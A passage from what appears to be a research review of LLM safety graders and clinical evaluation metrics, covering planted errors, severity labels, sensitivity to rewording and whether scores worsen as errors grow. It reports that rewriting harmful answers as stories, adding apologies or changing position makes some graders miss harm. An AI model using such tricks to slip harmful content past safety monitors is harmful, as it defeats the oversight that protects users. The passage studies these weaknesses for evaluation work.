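| C–D | An error that reached the patient without harm, though the patient may have needed monitoring or treatment to prevent harm | S1: no harm, or monitoring only |
| E–F | Temporary harm that required treatment or a hospital stay | S2: temporary harm that requires treatment |
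| G–I | Permanent harm, treatment to keep the patient alive, or death | S3: the same outcomes as potential harm |

NCC MERP describes the index as a way to track medication errors by the severity of their outcome. The accompanying flowchart (NCC MERP, 2001) includes questions such as whether the error reached the patient and whether any harm was temporary. The index wasn't designed to grade text, and a grader sees the chatbot's answer before any of this has happened.

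The same thyroid answer could belong in different categories depending on what happens to the patient. If a pharmacist notices the 5-milligram dose before the patient takes any, the error belongs in category B. If the patient takes one dose and comes to no harm, it belongs in category C. A hospital stay followed by full recovery would make it F, and a death would make it I. Using the index to label text therefore requires judging what could plausibly happen instead of what did happen, and the index offers no guidance on how likely an outcome has to be.

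Ghafouri set severity levels using rules based on the type of error, the task and the relevant laboratory results. A medication dose ten times too high is always S3, and a dose ten times too low is S2. Skipping magnesium replacement is S3 if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 milligrams per decilitre. Anyone who applies these rules to the same case will get the same level, whereas a panel of radiologists might not agree.

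The severity levels are consistent, but they may still be wrong, and no clinician has reviewed them. The danger of a tenfold overdose depends on the drug and on whether the patient takes it once or for a month. Only 12 of the 416 planted faults are at the top level, S3. Nine of those are overdoses, two involve ignored laboratory results and one is a wrong clinical code, so any result for S3 faults is mostly a result about overdoses.

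People can also find the original categories hard to tell apart. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers asked users of a medication-error database to categorise 27 scenarios with the index. The researchers merged its nine categories into six for the analysis, partly because users could interpret some as substantially similar. Ghafouri's version has only four levels. Neither version helps with harmful content, such as weapon instructions, because the index covers only medication errors.

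### Injected errors

Error injection gives a tester unusually good evidence that an error exists. A tester who changes "50 micrograms" to "5 milligrams" knows where the error is and what the text said before, so no expert has to find it. But the edit doesn't show how much harm the new dose could do, so the tester still has to get the severity label from clinicians, a rubric or a rule. Asking a model to write "a severe error" doesn't solve this, because the request only shows what kind of error the tester wanted.

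Even the existence of the error needs checking, particularly when the error is an omission. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, and a panel of models from two families then checked the results. Only 71 passed. Among the 55 failures, the panel found that:

- the fact was still present somewhere in 29 notes
- 28 notes no longer read naturally
- the edit had damaged other facts in 18 notes
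- some of the deleted text had never stated the target fact in 15 notes

These add up to more than 55 because some notes failed several checks.

Removing a fact completely is difficult because facts are often repeated in clinical notes. A doctor might record a symptom under the patient's history and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. The share was higher, at 51.6%, among critical items describing something a scribe could get wrong. Some of the targets also combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history, which made them even harder to remove completely.

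Without this check, 29 notes would have been labelled as omissions even though they still contained at least part of the fact. A grader that correctly passed them would have been scored as missing 29 errors. Fox and colleagues excluded the notes that failed, but the remaining facts tend to be ones a doctor wrote down only once, so they aren't a representative sample of what a scribe might leave out.

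The label "harmless" needs the same scrutiny. In the overclaiming test by Chen and colleagues, only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless passed the annotators' check, compared with 246 of the 288 meant to change a claim. One problem was that the model that wrote the edits had padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of them. After the team added an automatic filter for such phrases, this fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

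A grader that changed its verdict on the first batch would have looked oversensitive, even though it may have detected the same change the annotators did.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error can pass all these checks and still be unlike the errors that models make on their own. Software testers had the same worry about mutation testing. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014) compared mutants, which are planted bugs, with 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after controlling for how much of the code each suite ran. But some real bugs had no counterpart among the mutants.

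This is decent evidence that planted bugs can help compare one test suite with another, but a suite that catches 90% of planted bugs may not catch 90% of real ones. The study also covered only program code and didn't compare the severity of planted and real bugs, so it supports error injection for safety graders only by analogy.

More direct evidence from Fox and colleagues suggests that planted errors can be too easy to detect. One of their graders had a paired win rate of 0.939 on content the team had added or altered, but only 0.827 on errors physicians had curated for another benchmark. The two sets of errors came from different texts, which may explain part of the gap. The physician-curated errors also aren't a random sample of what models get wrong.

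The difference was larger on 261 notes from commercial scribes. One checking method had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on the constructed notes and 22.4% on the real ones. The constructed notes each had one planted gap, while real notes tend to be incomplete in several places. Some of the extra alarms may have been correct, since real notes counted as clean if a review panel had cleared them, and that depends heavily on the panel's standard. In a separate experiment, changing the standard moved the share of notes with something to report from 27.8% to 96.5%.

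Designers can try to make planted errors more like natural ones by copying mistakes that people and models often make. Radiologists helped develop *ReXErr-v1*, a dataset of chest X-ray reports that each contain three planted errors drawn from a list of frequent human and AI mistakes. *ReXErr-v1* describes these errors as closely mimicking real ones. A tester could check this by ranking several graders on the planted errors and on natural ones, then seeing whether the rankings match. But with three errors in each report, a low score doesn't show which error the grader noticed.

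### Labels inherited from how the data were made

Some test sets get their labels without anyone reading the answers. A developer might collect answers from a strong model and a weak model, then label every answer from the weak model as worse. Chen and colleagues call this a provenance-inherited label, because it records where an answer came from. Even correct labels of this kind can make a poor test, because if the weak model also writes shorter answers, a grader that judges only by length will score well.

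Chen and colleagues tested how well surface features predict the labels in five public datasets that researchers use to validate graders. They built simple predictors from features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. The predictors picked the labelled answer in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually, so it has no comparable figure.

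RewardBench is one of the four, and its designers made sure that the preferred answer was no longer than the rejected one, so that graders couldn't succeed by favouring long answers. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench had the lowest figure of the four, 54.7%, probably because its designers wrote each answer in three different styles.

The highest figure, 67.4%, came from MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by people who compared the answers. Inheritance therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicted the opposite order. People may have voted partly for length, or the longer answers may have been better. The same method was correct for 99.6% of pairs in a dataset whose labels depended entirely on how the answers were produced.

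A surface score of 62% raises the baseline from 50% to 62%, but it doesn't discredit a grader that agrees with 90% of the labels. None of these sets measures severity, since their labels only record which answer is better. Surface features could still reveal the correct labels in a safety test. If every safe answer in a test of harmful content were a refusal, a grader could get full marks by recognising "I can't help with that".

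Injected errors have the same problem, because their labels also reflect whether the tester edited the text. Matched pairs keep length and style nearly equal, but an edit can leave traces. In one of Fox and colleagues' notes, deleting a clause left a full stop next to a semicolon, and the team then fixed the punctuation. Running a predictor that uses only surface features on the finished pairs would show whether traces like this remain.

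### Which label supports which claim

How good the labels need to be depends on what a tester wants to claim about a grader.

| Claim | Labels that can support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The grader notices a particular error | Injected errors, after checks on both the edit and the clean version | Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| It notices departures from a trusted document | A reference document whose relevant facts someone has verified | A departure may be harmless, or even a correction |
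| It ignores harmless variation | Harmless edits that several people have confirmed independently | People can disagree about what is insignificant |
| It penalises severe errors more than minor ones | Injected errors with severity grades from a rule or rubric that clinicians have checked | The grades are least certain for errors of similar severity |
| Its threshold for "unsafe" matches doctors' judgement | Independent ratings from several clinicians, with reasons | Clinicians differ in strictness |
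| It catches a certain share of severe errors in use | Expert ratings of a representative sample of real outputs | Severe errors may be too rare to count reliably |

Findings from the same study can need different labels. Ghafouri's result that MedGemma passed four of nine tenfold overdoses depends only on the record of what was edited. Any claim that graders are more likely to catch faults with greater potential harm also depends on the four harm levels, which no clinician has reviewed.

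A test can rely less on contested grades by comparing only errors that differ widely in severity, such as an overdose and a mistake about where a gland is located. Hardly any clinician would rate the gland error as worse. But a grader could pass such a test and still treat a harmless variation, such as taking a tablet with breakfast, as seriously as a tenfold overdose.

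## Whether harmless rewording changes the verdict

To check whether a grader ignores harmless rewording, a tester changes one surface feature of an answer, such as its tone, length, order or format, and confirms that the meaning has not changed. The grader then judges each version separately, and the tester counts how often the verdict changes.

One way to keep the content the same is to add text around the answer without changing it. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this and used a program to confirm that the original answer was still there, byte for byte. Another way is to have a language model rewrite the whole answer. This allows bigger changes of style, but the model can alter the meaning by accident, so people have to read the results. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) collected new human labels for its rewritten answers without showing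 the old ones.

The rate of changed verdicts depends on which changes the tester counts. For their main figure, Zhou and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong. When they put a disclaimer in front of 300 harmful answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed ten verdicts, all from "safe" to "unsafe", so its rate was 0%. Counting changes in both directions gives 3.3%. The ten changes were corrections, but they still show inconsistency, because a disclaimer doesn't make an answer more harmful.

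### Verdicts that change on identical text

A grader sometimes changes its verdict when it judges the same text again. Testers usually try to prevent this by setting the grader's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to 0. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, repeated safety comparisons with 11 graders at this setting. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0% for Mistral 8x7B to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

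The changes in the grader's verdicts were traced partly to the servers, which run slightly different code depending on how they batch incoming requests. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change a verdict when the grader is nearly undecided. Most of the changes cancelled out in the totals, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

A tester therefore has to measure how often a grader changes its verdict on identical text before attributing a change to the rewording. If a grader changes 4% of its verdicts after a rewording and 3% on identical text, the rewording may have had very little effect. Zhou and colleagues graded each original answer three times and counted the answers that got mixed verdicts. The rates ranged from 0.5% to 4.8% across graders, excluding Llama Guard 4. For that grader they had repeated verdicts only on altered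 answers, and the rate was 0.3%.

DeepSeek-Chat's verdicts disagreed across three runs 4.8% of the time, which was higher than the effect of any of the additions on its verdicts. This comparison makes the grader look slightly better than it should, because three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than two. For independent yes/no verdicts, disagreement is exactly 1.5 times as likely across three runs as between two, so the 4.8% corresponds to about 3.2% between two runs.

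Scores are noisier than verdicts, because a small change in score affects the verdict only if the score crosses the cut-off. In the overclaiming test by Chen and colleagues, the share of sentences that got the same score twice ranged from 41% to 100% across the seven graders.

A grader can also give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be biased by the order in which it sees the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on general answer quality, not safety, and showed them pairs of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat reliability above 0.95, yet one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 63% with Gemini. Averaging repeated runs would not remove this bias, but swapping the order exposes it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split, while GPT-5.4 was about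 eight points away.

### Apologies, order and length

*Safer or Luckier?* tests in detail how surface features affect safety grading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Larger and smaller models from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families graded the pairs by choosing the safer answer or declaring a tie.

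In one test, the grader compared an answer with a modified copy of that answer, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the modified copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of comparisons. In the other test, the grader compared answers from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured how far a model's win rate moved when they modified all its answers. For position, a positive number means the grader favoured the first answer.

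| Feature | Copy against original: range (median size) | Shift in a model's win rate: range (median size) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 (49) | −8 to +15 (8) |
| Position in the pair | −36 to +64 (1) | −29 to +18 (13) |
| Fake citation of an authority | −48 to +2 (7) | −8 to 0 (5) |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to +8 (8) | −2 to 0 (1) |
| Closing offer of more help | −17 to +10 (2) | −1 to +2 (0) |

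The first column overstates how much a feature matters in practice, because even a faint preference can decide every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97 points for the apologetic copy, but when the answers differed, an apology moved a model's win rate by only 15 points, which is still enough to reorder a leaderboard. By contrast, most graders favoured one position only when the answers differed, and recognised identical answers as identical in either order.

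The apology is also a questionable example of harmless variation, because along with a polite tone it added a false claim that the chatbot couldn't respond, right before the response. A grader shouldn't rate the answer as safer because of the apology, but the test can't separate the effect of politeness from that of the apparent refusal. The results for length are easier to interpret. Longer wording barely affected win rates, and where graders favored one version, it was usually the shorter one.

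The graders matched the majority human verdict 62% to 71% of the time, and those with higher agreement weren't reliably less sensitive to surface features. Larger models generally agreed with people more often, but they weren't consistently less sensitive either.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried panels of graders that decided by majority vote. One panel contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. A third contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because some of their position biases ran in opposite directions. The third panel was the steadiest and showed much smaller effects than single graders, though apologies and position still affected it.

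Voting helps when graders make different mistakes. Nine of the 11 graders strongly favoured the apologetic copy, including two of the three on the best panel, so a majority of that panel could easily make the same error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the panel using results from the same tests, so its advantage might be smaller on new data.

### Changing the style of the whole answer

Restyling a whole answer can lead a grader to miss much more harm. Eiras and colleagues took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, formal news and a story. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time. Four models trained specifically as safety graders then judged every version.

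| Grader | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, as a story | False alarms, original | False alarms, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench grader | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench grader's rate of missed harm rose by 0.24, meaning it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers. Three of the graders became more lenient with stories, missing more harm but raising fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Because style shifts graders in different directions, a developer can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

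Bullet points had almost no effect on misses. News style doubled the HarmBench grader's miss rate to 24% but changed the other graders' rates by at most two points, or one answer out of 50. The larger shifts are less likely to be noise. More verdicts may have changed than these shifts show, because a new miss and a corrected one cancel out in the overall rate.

The human labels confirm that a harmful answer was still harmful after the rewrite, but not that it was equally harmful, since a story could leave out details that made the original more usable. Such a loss of detail wouldn't justify a pass under a yes/no policy, but it would matter for a grader that scores severity. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate attacks could make some graders pass every harmful answer, which is a security problem rather than harmless variation.

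### Tests with newer graders

Tone had a much smaller effect in the 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues, which used 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals. Some of their additions introduced a new claim, so the fairest test of harmless variation is the group of additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer, a remark about ethics or a moralising closing line. These turned 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's into errors, both several times the graders' noise rates. For the other language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the rate was 0.6% or less.

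The largest effect of a single tone-only addition was 4.8%, when GPT-4o-mini graded harmful answers preceded by a remark about ethics. With a shorter prompt focused on specific, actionable harm, the same model made no such errors. But under that prompt, a stern lecture after a refusal caused errors in 2.3% of cases, up from 0.4%.

Zhou and colleagues' results show that some recent graders can ignore changes of tone almost completely. But their study isn't a clean replication of the 2025 results, because adding a sentence changes an answer much less than rewriting it as a story. They also used small and mid-range models, not frontier ones. The problem with storytelling may therefore still exist.

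Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested a wider range of edits. The harness is an open-source tool from RAND that generates altered answers and lets a person accept, edit or reject them. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as graders. Two of the test sets, HarmBench and FORTRESS, were about harmful content. FORTRESS covers national security and public safety. The figures below are averages over the four graders.

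| Edit | Correct verdicts, FORTRESS | Correct verdicts, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated grading) | 83% | 68% |
| Spacing or indentation, three versions | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer wording | 65% | 77% |
| Rewrite that reverses the correct verdict | 50% | 63% |

The table reports accuracy rather than how often verdicts changed, so a grader that misjudged the original and kept the same verdict after the change is still marked wrong. The first row gives the graders' accuracy on the original outputs for comparison. On HarmBench, extra spaces and indents lowered accuracy by 7 to 18 points, while paraphrasing didn't lower it. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 26 points and layout changes lowered it by at most 11.

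Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting causes larger drops than changes of wording, but the FORTRESS results show the opposite. Dev and colleagues started with only about ten answers per test set, so one or two unusual answers could produce either pattern. Their essay results are even weaker evidence, because on student essays scored from 1 to 6, the graders matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when the text hadn't changed, and more often than that after most of the layout edits.

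### Rewording the grader's instructions

Rewording the grader's prompt can also change the verdict. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a prompt with the same definition of harm and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers was 13.3% with one prompt and 37.5% with another, a difference of 24.2 points. Some of the prompts also differed in structure or in whether they gave the grader an expert persona, but among prompts that differed only in wording, the gap still reached 20.1 points.

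Most of the variation between prompts came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is often debatable whether an answer is harmful. The measured rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and by no more than 5.4 points in any category other than copyright. The wording seems to have changed the grader's strictness most where the definition of harm was open to interpretation.

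Zhang has no human labels for these answers, so there is no way to tell which prompt produced the most accurate verdicts. Still, a developer who rewords a grading prompt between two model releases could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model's safety.

### Which edits are really harmless

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the edit was harmless, and people don't always agree on whether it was. Chen and colleagues solved part of this problem with a phrase filter. Before they added it, 67.4% of padded sentences were judged to change the claim, and three rounds of new instructions to the writing model had failed to fix this. With the filter, the share fell to 10.9%.

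The annotators still disagreed about as often as before, but now over added explanatory phrases, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator judged that 32 of the 46 filtered sentences had changed the claim, while the other two found almost no changes. This annotator had agreed with the others 87.7% of the time on the main set, so carelessness wasn't the cause. The written instructions didn't specify whether describing something more precisely changes a claim about it.

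Three kinds of edit were clear cases. The second column gives the agreement between pairs of annotators, and the last column gives the average over the seven graders.

| Edit | Annotator agreement | Edits used | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, such as bold text or a list | 100% | 20 | 2.9% |
| Register (more formal wording) | 97.6% | 54 | 5.3% |
| Order of clauses | 97.1% | 22 | 8.4% |

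These rates are low partly because Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept each grader's overall rate at or below 10%. The differences between the rates are also uncertain, because there were only 20 to 54 edits of each kind.

Not all of these edits would be safe in medical advice. Reordering the clauses of a scientific sentence usually preserves the claim, but reordering "stop the old tablet, then start the new one" changes the instruction. A more formal version of "call an ambulance now" might lose the urgency. Testers have to check whether an edit is harmless for each kind of answer, ideally with people who know how readers would act on that answer.

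### Comparing steadiness with the response to real errors

A low rate of changed verdicts after harmless rewording is a good sign only if the grader also responds to real errors, because a grader that passed every output would have a low rate too. In the test by Chen and colleagues, reordering clauses changed 8.4% of verdicts, but deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21.0%, and strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", changed only 44.5%.

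The FORTRESS results from Dev and colleagues raise the same concern in safety grading. The four graders averaged 78% accuracy after layout changes but only 50% on answers rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. Testing layout changes alone would have made these graders look much more accurate. The sample is tiny, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewritten answers, though a human reviewer accepted them.

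Zhou and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence. Before any additions, GPT-4o-mini correctly flagged 291 of the 300 harmful answers and Llama Guard 4 flagged 277, so neither grader's verdicts were steady merely because it passed everything. However, the safe answers in the study were refusals. Telling a refusal from a harmful answer is far easier than noticing "5 milligrams" in otherwise correct advice, so a grader could pass both parts of the test and still miss the overdose.

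## Whether scores get worse as errors get worse

A grader can detect the hundredfold thyroid overdose and still score it no lower than the misplaced gland. The severity probe tests for this using copies of one document, each containing a more dangerous error than the last. The grader is monotonic if the score worsens from each copy to the next.

For the thyroid answer, the copies might give the dose as 60, 500 and 5,000 micrograms instead of 50. Each edit changes one number in the same place, so the amount of changed text alone can't explain a falling score.

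A ladder with five levels contains ten pairs of levels. The strictest summary is the share of ladders on which every step goes the right way, called a perfect chain. A gentler one is Kendall's tau, written τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If a grader scores the five levels 90, 80, 85, 60 and 40, only one of the ten pairs, the second and third levels, is in the wrong order. τ is therefore (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, but the chain still counts as broken. Random scores without ties would produce an unbroken chain on one ladder in 120, on average.

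Ties are harder to judge. A grader that gives 0 to both the 500- and 5,000-microgram answers does not lower the score as the error gets worse, although a filter would be right to block both. The tie matters more in training, because a model that has started giving overdoses gets no extra reward for giving smaller ones.

### Significant and insignificant errors in radiology reports

In *ReEvalMed*, which also questioned the radiologists' error counts, Li and colleagues tested whether scores get worse as errors get worse. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 50 chest X-ray reports from a large public collection and 20 from ReXVal, changing one of 12 aspects at a time, such as the location of a finding, its size or the style of the wording. Clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs, half with a clinically significant error and half with an insignificant one.

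A significant error might change a 3-centimetre mass to an 8-centimetre one, while an insignificant error might change the distance between the tip of a breathing tube and the fork of the windpipe from 1 centimetre to 0.9. Nine metrics then scored each rewritten report against its original, with higher scores meaning a better report. Only GREEN works like a safety grader, because it is the only one that uses a large language model to find and explain clinically significant errors.

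| Metric | What it compares | Mean score, significant errors | Mean score, insignificant errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert-F1 | 14 chest-disease labels | 87.68 | 90.41 | +2.73 |
| GREEN | Errors found by a language model | 74.30 | 74.76 | +0.46 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word meanings | 97.31 | 92.99 | −4.32 |
| AlignScore | Whether one text supports the other | 71.50 | 63.06 | −8.44 |
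| RaTEScore | Medical terms, weighted by importance | 89.20 | 76.42 | −12.78 |
| METEOR | Matching words and synonyms | 89.40 | 70.20 | −19.20 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 87.90 | 65.95 | −21.95 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Medical terms and their relations | 81.35 | 58.56 | −22.79 |
| BLEU | Shared short phrases | 78.48 | 41.89 | −36.59 |

Reports with harmless errors should score clearly higher on average than reports with dangerous ones. For seven metrics, the reports with dangerous errors scored higher. GREEN's averages for the two groups are almost identical, and so are their confidence intervals (70.9 to 77.7 and 70.6 to 78.9).

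GREEN scored harmless and dangerous errors almost equally overall, but its scores differed widely within some categories, in both directions. Li and colleagues split the pairs into 20 categories by aspect and type of error. GREEN scored the harmless errors higher in ten and the dangerous errors higher in the other ten. It did well on errors about the type of scan, averaging 91.0 for harmless errors and 69.2 for dangerous ones. When the rewrite added a false statement about how serious a finding was, GREEN averaged 56.7 for harmless additions and 82.7 for dangerous ones. Each average covers only ten pairs, so some of these gaps are probably noise.

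The way Li and colleagues built the pairs explains much of the table. In the pairs with dangerous errors, they kept most of the report around the changed words. In the harmless pairs, they cut the surrounding text, sometimes leaving only the changed part, so that a pair couldn't score high just because two long reports looked alike.

Using short fragments made the harmless edits look much bigger. Changing two words in a 50-word report leaves 96% of the words in place, while changing two words in a six-word fragment leaves 67%. A metric that counts shared words would therefore score the fragment lower even if both edits were equally harmless. Metrics that weigh errors against matching findings have a similar problem, because a short fragment contains few findings to offset points deducted by mistake.

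The result is still a fair criticism of BLEU and similar metrics, since the size of an edit shouldn't affect a measure of clinical harm. It is weaker evidence about GREEN because the test never compares a harmless edit with a dangerous one of the same size in the same report.

### Why the scores went up

Li and colleagues also rewrote each of four ReXVal reports at five levels of severity, then averaged the four scores at each level.

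| Group | Type of change | Example | Average scores, compared with the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wording only | A softer recommendation to reposition a tube | |
| 1 | Minor factual error | "Mild cardiomegaly" becomes "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette" | Lower |
| 2 | One significant error | A finding moves to different lobes of the lungs | Higher |
| 3 | Several significant errors, usually three | A report that ruled out fluid and pneumonia now describes a collapsed lung, fluid and consolidation | Lower |
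| 4 | A logical contradiction | A report notes that a catheter is out, then describes it as badly positioned | Higher |

All nine metrics followed this pattern. Scores rose from group 1 to group 2, so a report with one dangerous error scored better than a report with trivial ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the size of the edits, because the minor errors in group 1 often involved rewriting more text, while the single error in group 2 left most of the report intact. The same explanation fits the second rise, since a contradiction can take just one added sentence, while three false findings change several.

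The scores fell when the edits grew and rose when the edits shrank, regardless of whether the errors became more severe. A metric that measured only the amount of changed text would have produced the same pattern. Li and colleagues accept that even the two falls may reflect the extent of the changes more than clinical severity.

The agreement between the nine metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all scored the same 20 rewritten reports. Each group had only four reports, so one unusual rewrite would affect all nine metrics and make up a quarter of its group's average on each. Li and colleagues were not trying to rank the metrics, so they did not run significance tests.

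Group 4 also may not be worse than group 3. Li and colleagues ranked contradictions as the most serious errors because they severely damage clinicians' trust in a report. But a doctor who reads that a catheter is both gone and badly positioned will probably check, whereas three invented findings could form a coherent report and lead to treatment without a check. If clinicians ranked the groups by likely harm to the patient, some might swap the last two, and the second rise would then be correct.

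### A larger ladder with synonyms at every level

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, dealt with part of the problem by changing the wording at every level, including the harmless one. Their test, called SSREE, started with 3,000 MRI, CT and X-ray reports from one hospital, which they de-identified and translated into English. They kept the 2,448 reports that contained at least three abnormal findings and one normal one, and produced five versions of each:

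- **L1:** synonyms and reordering, with no change of meaning
- **L2:** one abnormal finding becomes normal
- **L3:** two abnormal findings become normal
- **L4:** all abnormal findings become normal
- **L5:** every finding is reversed, so normal findings also become abnormal

GPT-5 then turned each edited list of findings back into an ordinary report. L1 already differs from the original in wording and order, so a metric can't separate L1 from L2 just by detecting changed words.

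SSREE accompanies a new metric, RadSEM, in which GPT-5 splits both reports into single findings and pairs the ones that agree. GPT-5 is not allowed to pair contradictory statements, such as "effusion" and "no effusion". Fixed code then calculates the score.

In one L3 report, the two reversed findings were a mild curvature of the spine and a prominent aorta. RadSEM counted four abnormal findings as matched and those two as missing, which gives 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 2) = 0.80. It counted 15 normal findings as matched and two as unsupported, which gives 2 × 15 / (2 × 15 + 2) = 0.94. Abnormal findings carry 90% of the weight, so the report scored 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.81.

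Yang and colleagues compared RadSEM with 11 other metrics on SSREE. They also ran a simpler test with 599 sets of texts, each with an original, a rewrite with synonyms and a rewrite with the opposite meaning. A metric passes if it scores the synonym version higher than the opposite-meaning version. Ties count as failures in every column of the table except τ, which is adjusted for ties.

| Metric | τ | Neighbouring levels in order | Perfect chains | Synonyms above opposites |
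|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadSEM | 0.957 | 95.0% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| RaTEScore | 0.597 | 70.5% | 22.4% | 62.4% |
| BLEU-1 | 0.555 | 63.4% | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| BLEU-2 | 0.551 | 64.2% | 10.7% | 51.3% |
| GREEN | 0.525 | 55.7% | 5.3% | 98.0% |
| BLEU-3 | 0.482 | 62.8% | 9.0% | 49.2% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.448 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 44.7% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.427 | 60.7% | 6.7% | 41.6% |
| METEOR | 0.422 | 59.9% | 5.8% | 52.4% |
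| BLEU-4 | 0.419 | 60.9% | 8.0% | 48.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 52.2% | 2.5% | 47.2% |
| CIDEr | 0.267 | 55.6% | 4.9% | 46.4% |

Metrics that count shared words often ranked L4 and L5 in the wrong order. BLEU-1 scored L5 above L4 in 65% of reports, even though L5 is wrong about everything. L4 replaces every abnormal finding with a normal one, which reduces the overlap with an original that describes disease. L5 puts abnormal findings back in the wrong places, which increases the overlap again.

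GREEN's results are harder to interpret. It scored the synonym version above the version with the opposite meaning in 587 of 599 cases, but scored L1 above L2 in only 54% of reports. Chance is below 50% when ties count as failures, and GREEN seems to have had many ties, so the 54% may not be as close to chance as Yang and colleagues say. If there were no ties, GREEN's τ of 0.525 would mean that 76% of all pairs were in the right order, but only 66% were. GREEN also often put levels in the wrong order.

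One likely reason is that the reversed statement is most or all of the text in the simpler test, but may be one finding among many in a full report (there were 21 in the worked example). The mix of scans may also have put GREEN at a disadvantage, since its error categories come from chest X-ray reports. Either way, a grader that detects a reversed finding in a short text may not change its score when the same error appears in a full report.

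RadSEM leads partly because the test favors it. Its developers also designed the test, SSREE, which edits exactly the units that RadSEM scores. GPT-5 both wrote the test reports and did RadSEM's splitting and matching. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test suits their metric and describe it as a stress test, not a full clinical benchmark. The result also depends on the rule for matching findings, since a different rule lowered the share of perfect chains from 81.9% to 67.2%.

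Severity in SSREE is mostly a count of reversed findings. Synonyms make the harmless version look different, but the number of edits still rises with severity, so a metric could get a perfect score by counting errors without distinguishing dangerous errors from minor ones. RadSEM does little more than count errors. It deducts as much for a missed curvature of the spine as for a missed tumour, if each counts as one abnormal finding.

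Counting errors could even produce the wrong order. If L2 hides a collapsed lung and L3 hides a curved spine and a prominent aorta, L2 is more dangerous, but SSREE marks a metric wrong for scoring L2 lower than L3. To separate harm from quantity, a tester has to keep the number of errors fixed and vary how dangerous they are. Ghafouri's planted faults in hospital records come closer to this, because their four levels reflect potential harm.

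### Harmful answers and useless ones

Harmful content, unlike medical advice, usually becomes more dangerous as it becomes more complete. A grader therefore has to judge how much practical help an answer gives, as well as whether its subject is alarming.

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RadSEM's, tested this with more than 3,500 prompt-answer pairs. It counts an answer as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Each harmful prompt has four harmful answers and eight harmless ones: three safe answers (a refusal, a warning and a safer suggestion), three irrelevant answers, a repetition of the prompt and an empty agreement such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide.

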